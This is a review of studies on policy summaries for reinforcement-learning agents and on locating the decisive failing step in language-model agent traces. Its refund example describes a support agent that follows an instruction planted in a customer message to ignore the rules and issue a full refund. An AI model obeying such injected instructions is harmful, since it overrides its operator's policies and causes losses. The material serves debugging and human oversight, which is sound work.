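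The best agent could escape ghosts and eat power pellets, which let it eat ghosts for 200 points each. Its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this skill, but the opening clips did not, and only some of the random summaries did. Viewers of the opening clips probably saw the agent take risks without seeing what it could gain from them.

Some participants also judged agents by how much of the maze they had cleared. The maze is nearly full early in any game, whereas a later clip shows that the agent has survived and eaten a lot. This clue to the hidden score may explain part of the advantage that selected clips had over opening footage. Random clips contain the same clue, so the odds ratio of 2.38 between selected and random clips is a better estimate of what selecting by Q-values adds.

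### Planted errors in Pong

The hospital robot misjudges the stairs, so a summary based on its Q-values would leave the staircase out. Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice such omissions. They told 72 people about a policy for playing Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. They made up sets of critical states instead of taking them from a trained policy. Some participants saw a set with one error, which was a wrong action, a state that wasn't really critical, or a missing kind of critical state. Others saw a correct set or heard only that the policy won 95% of its games.

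People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). Neither a missing critical state nor an unnecessary one significantly lowered any of these ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is simple enough for people to give a policy the benefit of the doubt.

Each of the six groups had only about 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People whose set omitted states or included unnecessary ones said they would take control in particular situations somewhat more often than people who saw the correct set, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

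The answers about taking control also weaken the argument that seeing a few critical states is enough for a supervisor. Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take control in a critical situation similar to one where they had seen the policy act correctly.

### Two policies for a simulated car

Huang and colleagues then showed each of sixty people two real trained policies for steering a car on a highway, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Depending on their group, participants saw each policy in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute video. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

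Only the people who had seen critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but that difference was not significant. The analysis combined all seven critical situations, so it shows that people could tell the policies apart, but not whether they took over in the situations the worse policy would have mishandled.

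People who saw critical states were also less likely to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this increased trust as a benefit, but it isn't clear that it was warranted for both policies. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640. Many of these crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. Even so, a summary that makes people less likely to take control is an improvement only if they were taking control too often before.

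### Selected clips with other explanations

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether selection still helped when viewers also saw saliency maps, which color the parts of the screen that contributed most to an agent's decision. Their three Pac-Man agents were neural networks trained with different rewards: one for the ordinary score, one only for eating power pellets, and one with an extra penalty for being caught.

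States were ranked by the gap between the two highest Q-values rather than between the highest and the lowest. The game accepts nine joystick moves, several of which have the same effect, and two of the agents had largely ignored some of them, so the lowest Q-value was often a poorly informed guess.

The 133 participants each saw one of four kinds of summary. They chose the better player from each pair of agents and picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. The table shows their average results. Guessing would give 50% in the first task, and higher scores are better in the second.

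| Summary | Correct choice of agent | Score for identifying objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without the maps, selected clips led to significantly better choices of agent (p = 0.014). With the maps, the advantage shrank to six points and was not significant (p = 0.18), mainly because the maps seemed to help people who saw random clips. Selected clips helped people identify the important objects whether or not they had maps (p = 0.008 without maps, p = 0.00003 with them).

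The maps produced no significant improvement in either task. Among people who saw random clips, the maps may have made it harder to identify the objects, but the researchers tested only for improvement. Many participants found the maps hard to interpret, and most did not mention them when explaining their answers.

Yael Septon and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with bars that split each Q-value into the kinds of reward the agent expects:

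Q(*s*, *a*) = Q₁(*s*, *a*) + Q₂(*s*, *a*) + …

For the delivery robot at the top of the stairs, the 9.2 for turning right might consist of 10 for the delivery and −0.8 for delay. The −10 for driving on might come entirely from the fall. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether a car gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane.

After excluding people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly, the study had 159 participants for Pac-Man and 127 for a highway simulator. Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped people identify the agent's priorities in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the highway simulator. The bars helped in both, and when they were shown, selecting states rather than using random ones made no significant difference overall.

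Selection may still have helped when a car's priorities were close in value. One car valued speeding up at 8 points and changing lanes at 5. With the bars, 55% of answers about that car's priorities were right when people saw selected states and 44% when they saw random ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Without the bars, the figures were 26% and 18%, both below the 33% or so expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

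Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway allowed too little variety in behavior for the choice of states to matter. They also think the bars may have suited the task too well, since they show an agent's priorities almost directly. The comparison between bars and clips is not entirely fair, because participants with bars saw still images while the others watched videos.

### An agent in unfamiliar surroundings

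Selected clips can mislead people badly when an agent faces conditions the clips don't show. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent in a small four-room maze, always starting it in the same room. It usually reached the goal from that room but usually failed from the room where they later tested it.

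Participants watched ten clips and then picked the agent's real behavior in the new room from three videos. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. People who had watched clips of critical states were right only 15% of the time, and people who had watched random clips were right 4% of the time. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere.

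Other participants saw the agent start from varied places around the maze, and 36% of their answers were right. They did significantly better than the other groups but barely better than guessing. In a separate task, participants predicted only whether the agent would succeed. The three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

Each group in the first task had only ten people. The researchers also selected critical states by low entropy, which Huang and colleagues had found less reliable than Q-values. But a better ranking would not have solved the main problem, because none of the recorded runs included the room where the test began. The hospital would face the same problem if it moved its robot to a building with different stairs.

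### Confidence and accuracy

Designers often ask people how sure they are, or how helpful they found a summary, because this is easier than testing what they understood. In these studies, people's answers often did not match their performance. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved people's choices over random clips for only one pair of agents, and it did not make people more confident about that pair. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS again led to better choices than random clips without raising confidence. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident about the easiest pair than HIGHLIGHTS did, without significantly improving their choices. For the hardest pair, it improved their choices and raised their confidence.

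In Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study, the choice of clips greatly changed how well people judged the agents but had no significant overall effect on their confidence. In Septon and colleagues' study, the reward bars improved people's answers but did not make them more satisfied or confident than video summaries did.

The same mismatch appears in more recent work on other kinds of summary. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated its tasks. They did better with a new kind of summary than with a separate graph for each agent, but they showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings.

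In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying pattern with a language-model agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Their display lists what a correct answer requires and what the agent has assumed, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace.

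Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. Judging by the detailed figures, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but their average confidence in those mistaken judgments was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The study is small, and the confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements encouraged false confidence, because the display repeated any false claims in the trace that a requirement had been met.

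In an earlier study by the same group, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable. They correctly judged only 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's main actions, compared with 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display was tested with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Still, an overview of sensible steps could plausibly reassure people even when the agent did one of them badly.

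Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary was sufficient because they don't know what it left out. A study of how people deal with differing perspectives makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't test it. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants about half of the information about a hypothetical situation, and these people tended to assume that they had enough to understand it.

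If the explanation is right, telling viewers how a summary was made might help. Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding figures for an agent's overall performance and a short description of what each clip is meant to show. For example, the hospital manager could learn that her two clips cover six of 20 steps and that the robot's Q-values determined which six. This wouldn't tell her about the missing staircase, but it might prompt her to ask about it.

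### Judging skill, predicting actions and taking over

Choosing the better player is a convenient test because researchers already know the answer from the agents' scores, but those scores also make it the task for which people least need a summary. Amir and Amir hid the scores so that participants had to rely on behavior, but someone choosing between two real agents could usually compare their results over thousands of runs. Clips are more useful for learning things an average score doesn't show, such as how an agent earns its score and where it is likely to fail.

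Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. A nurse may know that one robot delivers more medicines than another without knowing which way either will turn at the junction. The prediction study by Lage and colleagues showed that the best examples for predicting actions depend on how viewers reason. Even a nurse who can predict the robot's every move may not know when to step in, because she also has to recognize which moves are mistakes and judge whether she could do better.

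HIGHLIGHTS has also done less well when compared with stronger alternatives instead of random clips. People chose between Frogger players more accurately when they saw where the agents disagreed than when they saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and written summaries helped people recognize an agent about as well as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did. Selecting moments by Q-values may therefore be better than choosing them at random, but not the best method.

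Intervention is probably the most important of these tasks for safety and the one with the least evidence. Huang and colleagues showed people still images and asked what they would do, without the time pressure or boredom of supervising a real car. People who notice a problem may still fail to correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

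### What would settle the matter

The main result for HIGHLIGHTS has held up in several Pac-Man studies, but Ofra Amir is an author of all of them, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. Replications in this field can also be too small to be conclusive. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) repeated a study of a related method, which explains an action by pointing to earlier runs. The researchers doubled the number of participants from 10 to 20 and got similar results. About 72.5% picked a run that the method had identified, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since two of the four options counted as correct. The researchers concluded that they still had too few participants to support the original claim.

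In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call for tests based on what people do, such as debugging an agent or working with one, and for standard benchmarks that would make studies comparable. Such tests could directly measure whether selecting moments helps people with the tasks that matter most.

A decisive experiment would compare pairs of agents with similar average scores. One agent in each pair would have a dangerous blind spot that doesn't show in its own Q-values, like the robot at the stairs. Participants would watch clips ranked by the agent's Q-values, clips ranked by the effect of replacing each decision, or random clips, all for the same amount of time. They would then choose an agent, predict its actions in new situations and decide when to take over during live runs. Half of them would also learn how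 the clips were selected and how often each situation occurs.

The experiment would need many agents and several independently generated summaries of each, so that the results didn't depend on one clip that happened to work well. It would also need far more people than most of these studies had. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct with the usual statistical standards takes about 290 people per group if each gives one answer. Some participants should be people who would supervise such agents, since crowd workers may know too little about a task to notice what is missing.

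Huang and colleagues' case for critical states would be much stronger if people who saw clips ranked by the agent's own Q-values took over from the flawed agents at the right moments more often than people who saw random clips. If they did worse than the random-clip group, while people who saw clips from replacement tests did better, designers should stop relying on an agent's own estimates to choose what its supervisors see. If the groups differed only in how well they chose between agents, a table of scores would serve most buyers better than any of the clips.

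## Finding the decisive step in long traces of language-model agents

Scores may be enough for someone choosing between two agents, but a developer whose agent has failed also needs to know where it went wrong. If the agent is a language model, the developer can read its trace. Each step is recorded as text and contains some reasoning, a call to a tool such as a search engine or a company database, and the tool's reply. But the developer usually can't rank the steps by Q-value, because a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, not estimates of future reward. The trace can also be very long. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the failed attempts collected from one set of software tasks averaged about 120 steps each.

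*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a customer message containing a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Shah calls it a category error to pick the tool call as the harmful step, because the call only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier. A careless reader may well pick it because that is when the money leaves the account.

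Researchers disagree about whether reading a trace is enough to find the decisive step, or whether a tester has to change the step and rerun the rest of the task, as in the replacement tests on games. Reading takes less effort and works on any saved trace. Rerunning gives more direct evidence about causes, but the tester has to restore the agent's situation partway through the run.

### The Who&When benchmark

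The standard test of finding the decisive step by reading a trace is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps.

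A mistake at step *t* is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

where Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. τ is the original run, and τ′ is the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to be correct as well. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

Taken literally, this definition would nearly always pick the first mistake in the run, even one the agent noticed and repaired, because a run with no mistakes from that point on should succeed. The definition also describes replaying the run, but the labels came from three experts who read the logs and sometimes visited the websites an agent had used. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

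Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same steps in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining steps contained the mistake. The table shows how often it named the exact step, both when it was given the correct answer to the agents' question and when it wasn't.

| Way of reading | Short traces, with answer | Short traces, without | Long traces, with answer | Long traces, without | Average |
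|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 11.6% |

Later papers often quote the 14.2% accuracy, which is less than three percentage points better than guessing. But a summary may not need to identify the exact step, because it can show several consecutive steps. On the long traces, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, although an 11-step window also covers much of the shorter traces in that group.

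### How far reading has improved

By August 2026, the overall score had risen to 50.0%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached it with DuoTrace, a filter that learns what successful runs look like. DuoTrace keeps the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, and a language model then chooses among these. The best combination of DuoTrace and a language-model method found 58.7% of the labelled steps in short traces and 31.0% in long ones. Without the filter, the same language-model method scored 41.9% overall. *ReCast* (2026) reports a slightly higher score on long traces (33.3%) but a lower one on short traces (45.4%).

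Newer models also do much better than GPT-4o without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step most often in short traces, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in long ones, at 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long traces, about half of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with DuoTrace's. Claude Opus 5 named the right member of the team in 82% of the long traces but the right step in only 36%.

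A model's activations may also contain information about the decisive step that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, and it found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short traces, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt to the same model. However, a classifier trained on the labels could also learn where in a trace the labelled steps tend to fall, which would raise its score without using any information about the failure itself.

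### Mistakes that the agent repairs

Failed traces are hard to read partly because they contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed traces, and they found 381, or 7.6 per trace. Of the errors other than the decisive one in each trace, the agent later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and the rest had no effect, as when an agent miscounts its search results but never uses the count. A summary that listed every error would mostly report errors that didn't matter.

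Their method, TrajDebug, therefore tracks what happens to each error. A language model reads the trace and flags a step only if it can quote the mistaken statement and the instruction or earlier observation that it contradicts. It then groups errors that violate the same thing and checks whether the agent corrected them. An error remains a candidate if it is still visible in the final result, caused an irreversible change, or used more than half of the run before the agent recovered. Finally, the model chooses the candidate that best explains the failure and reports the step where it began.

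This procedure could handle the refund correctly. The decision, the tool call and the confirmation all violate the same refund policy, so TrajDebug would treat them as one error that began with the decision. Shah's example therefore shows a problem with reading traces carelessly more than with reading them at all.

Across seven sets of traces, TrajDebug identified the exact decisive step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% for the same model with an ordinary prompt and 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with just a prompt. On Who&When, TrajDebug found 48.4% of the labelled steps in short traces and 22.4% in long ones, where Claude Opus 4.6 found 27.6% with a prompt. TrajDebug's main advantage was on the longest traces, those from software tasks, where it found 24.4% of the decisive steps and the best prompted models found 17.4%.

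The diagnoses also helped agents. When Qi and colleagues gave an agent TrajDebug's feedback on its failures and let it retry those tasks, the average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. But feedback from a simple prompt raised it to 87.3%, and the agent might have completed some tasks on a second attempt without any feedback. In a harder test, the agent received feedback on past failures and then attempted different tasks. TrajDebug's feedback raised the success rate by 5.7 points, whereas feedback from the simple prompt made almost no difference.

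### Failures without a decisive step

Some failures can't be traced to any one step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers by changing records in a database. They looked for the first change after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer produce the right final records. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

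For those runs, the researchers followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In their data, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time without reading a word. On the failures with a step that replay could confirm, the rule does little better than chance. They therefore propose judging a method by its lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

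where a positional rule always names the first, middle or last step. By this measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other sets of traces.

Their test is stricter than the definition behind Who&When. An agent that gives up too early makes a mistake that someone could correct, but the mistake doesn't make the goal unreachable. The useful fact may then be something the agent never did, such as check whether a later flight was available, but a summary that has to name a step can only name the one where the agent stopped.

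### Rerunning the refund

Shah's method tests each step by keeping everything before it unchanged, having the same model produce a new action there, and letting the agent finish the run. Because a language model's output varies, the tester repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

Suppose the support agent decides to give the refund 60% of the time when it meets the planted instruction, and always carries out a decision it has made. With 20 reruns from each step, a tester might get these results:

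| Step at which the agent chooses again | Reruns that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 12 of 20 |
| Deciding to refund | 12 of 20 |
| Calling the refund tool | 20 of 20 |
| Writing the confirmation | 20 of 20 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because an agent that restarts from the lookup also has to make the decision again. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which the effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, called the "point of commitment". In this example, it is the decision to refund.

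A weakness of this rule is that its result depends on the number of reruns. If the agent backed out at the tool call in 2% of reruns, a test with 20 reruns would usually miss this, but one with 1,000 would detect it and move the point of commitment to the tool call. The tester should therefore also set a minimum effect size.

Like Shen and colleagues' criticality score, the method finds no decisive step if the agent follows the planted instruction every time. A tester can instead edit the customer's message, which Shah's software also allows. If removing the planted instruction stops the refunds, the message caused them, although it isn't one of the agent's own steps.

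The tool call can also count as decisive if the tester forces a different action there. Replacing it with a request for a manager's approval would prevent the refund, just as changing the decision would. A developer who wants to improve the agent's judgement should look at the decision, but a company that wants to stop improper refunds may be better off adding a check to the tool.

For failures that need two mistakes, Shah uses Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors. Suppose the delivery robot was late because it missed two turnings to the same ward, and would have been on time if it had taken either one. Suppose also that it misses each turning 30% of the time when it chooses again. If it chooses again at both, it is late 9% of the time. Keeping one of the original mistakes raises this to 30%, and keeping both raises it to 100%. Each mistake therefore adds 0.21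 to the probability of being late if the tester keeps it first and 0.70 if the tester keeps it second, an average of 0.455. In an artificial test with this structure, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes, and does not report how much compute it needs, which could be a lot. Rerunning a 120-step trace 20 times from each step takes 2,400 partial runs, equivalent to about 1,200 full ones. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because reruns with real tools could issue real refunds.

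### Who supplies the alternative?

Other replay methods have a language model propose a better action instead of letting the agent choose again.

| Method | Source of the new action | How the run continues | When the step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | The same agent | The agent finishes it many times | It is the last step where choosing again changes the result |
| CausalFlow | A language model writes three small corrections | Later steps run again, or a model predicts the result | At least one correction leads to success |
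| Critical Step Optimization | A stronger model proposes five alternatives | The original agent finishes it | A judge prefers the alternative, and the run then succeeds |

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tested their method on mathematics, programming, web search and medical questions. It turned 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) into successes, though the pass and fail counts for programming add up to more than the number of problems. The main experiments cost about $85 in model use, or roughly 15 cents per repaired run.

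These results are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. The researchers ran the corrected work only for programming tasks. For the other tasks, a language model judged whether the corrected work would succeed, and when the researchers checked 30 repairs by hand for each kind of search task, the model's judgment was wrong in about one in ten of the clear cases. The model that wrote the corrections also saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. A model that knows the answer can write it into almost any step, which repairs the run without showing that the step caused the failure. On the web-search questions, hiding the answer cut the success rate of individual corrections from 63% to 41%.

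Counting a step if any one of three corrections works also means that some steps may count by chance. If an agent would succeed in 30% of fresh attempts from a step anyway, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 66% of the time. Shah's procedure measures this variation directly, so a tester could use it as a control. A failure can also be repaired without finding the faulty step. In programming, a method that criticized and rewrote whole answers repaired 80% of its failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow, although its edits were larger.

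*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines reading a trace with replaying it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives at each step of a failed run, then scores them and the agent's own action from 0 to 1. If the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65, the agent continues the run from that alternative on its own. The researchers keep the alternative only if the agent then succeeds, and they train the agent to prefer it.

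Training on these examples raised a small agent's accuracy from 35.9% to 49.5% on 103 questions that require research with tools. Preparing a round of training used about 168 million tokens beyond those for the original runs, 19% more than a method that relied only on the judge's scores.

Their counts are some of the best evidence on how reading a trace compares with replaying it. The judge's scores alone produced 4,126 pairs of a poor action and a better alternative, but only 671 of them, about one in six, remained after replay. Replay without the judge produced 1,967 pairs, so the judge seems to have missed about two thirds of the replacements that worked. Some of the judge's choices that failed replay may still have been right, because a small agent can make a new mistake later in the run, and some successful reruns may have been lucky. Even so, training on the judge's untested choices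 gave only 43.6% accuracy.

Li and colleagues say their method supervises only 16% of steps. That figure may be the share of the judge's choices that survived replay, since 671 is also 16% of 4,126. If so, it doesn't show what proportion of all steps is critical.

For a single important failure, it makes sense to have a judge model read the trace and shortlist a few steps, then rerun the agent from each of those. With five candidates and 20 reruns each, the tester needs 100 partial runs instead of 2,400. Because the judge misses many decisive steps, it is also worth testing a few steps chosen at random to check whether the shortlist left out any that matter.

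### Other meanings of "critical"

Some methods select "critical" steps without identifying what caused a failure. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the shortest chain of evidence behind a search agent's answer. A language model works backwards from the answer and keeps a step only if that step supplied, or led directly to, evidence missing from the later steps already kept.

CRISP's instructions exclude any step that only ruled something out. Suppose a search agent finds two scholars called John Dunn and opens a page showing that one of them is the wrong man. CRISP would drop that step, even though someone checking the answer would want to know that the agent had considered whether it might be confusing the two.

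To test the selection, Mo and colleagues removed the final answers from 100 runs and had the agent continue from all or part of the record. It answered 35% of the questions correctly with the full record, 33% with only the critical steps, and 27% with only the other steps. With 100 questions, the gap between 33% and 27% could easily be due to chance, and the agent could also search again for whatever was missing. Rewarding agents for a higher share of critical steps reduced the number of turns they took by 15% on one benchmark and 33% on another, with about the same accuracy.

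Zhang and Sun (2026), in *AGORA*, use a definition suited to shortening the record that an agent has to reread before each action. A past step is critical if removing it changes what the agent does next. To measure this, they had the agent choose its next action four times with the step in the record and four times without it, then paired the choices:

*y* = (number of pairs with different actions) / 4

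A step can score high without mattering. If an agent picks between two searches at random, the step will score 0.5 on average even if removing it has no effect. Comparing its score with the score for pairs in which both choices used the full record would correct for this.

Zhang and Sun trained a small model on these scores to decide which steps to keep. When the target was a quarter of the original length, agents retained about 92% of their average reward. They retained 85% under a simple rule that always kept the task, the current observation and the last two steps, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the scores. AGORA keeps the chosen steps word for word and marks how many it left out between them, which would also be useful in a summary for people.

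These definitions give different results in the refund example. Rerunning the agent's choices identifies the decision to refund. CRISP would probably keep the lookup and the tool call, because the order record and the refund tool's reply are the evidence for the final confirmation. By AGORA's definition, the tool call is critical when the agent is about to write its confirmation, because without a record of the refund the agent might issue a second one. A summary that highlights "critical steps" should therefore state which definition it uses.

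Most of these methods were built for training, debugging or shortening prompts, and their evaluations measure agents' performance or agreement with labels. These evaluations don't show whether reading the selected steps helps a person understand a failure, or whether that person notices when the selection is wrong.

### When to keep the full trace

A summary of a failed run contains claims that readers can't check without the full trace. If the summary attributes the failure to a mistake at step 12, readers need the later steps to see whether the agent repaired it. They also need everything the summary left out to check a claim that there were no other serious errors. TrajDebug's quotations help with the first check because readers can search for them in the trace, but they don't help readers find errors that the model never flagged.

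Replay requires even more, and a log of the agent's actions alone is not enough. Shah points out that the tester has to reconstruct the agent's exact input, including its instructions, tool descriptions and all earlier messages. The log also needs the tools' replies, since a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

People need the full trace whenever they may have to establish responsibility for a run that affected the outside world, because they can't recreate the original events. They also need it when they may later care about something the summary's writers didn't consider, as Anthropic did when it searched transcripts for its models' unintended actions.

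A developer who can reproduce a run exactly has less need to store every step. Shah found that a model running locally, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, gave identical results when replayed. The developer could then keep the model, the seed, the instructions and the tools' replies, and regenerate the trace when necessary. The outputs of companies' online models often vary even at the least random setting, and a company may withdraw its model, so the saved trace may be the only way to check a summary of those runs.
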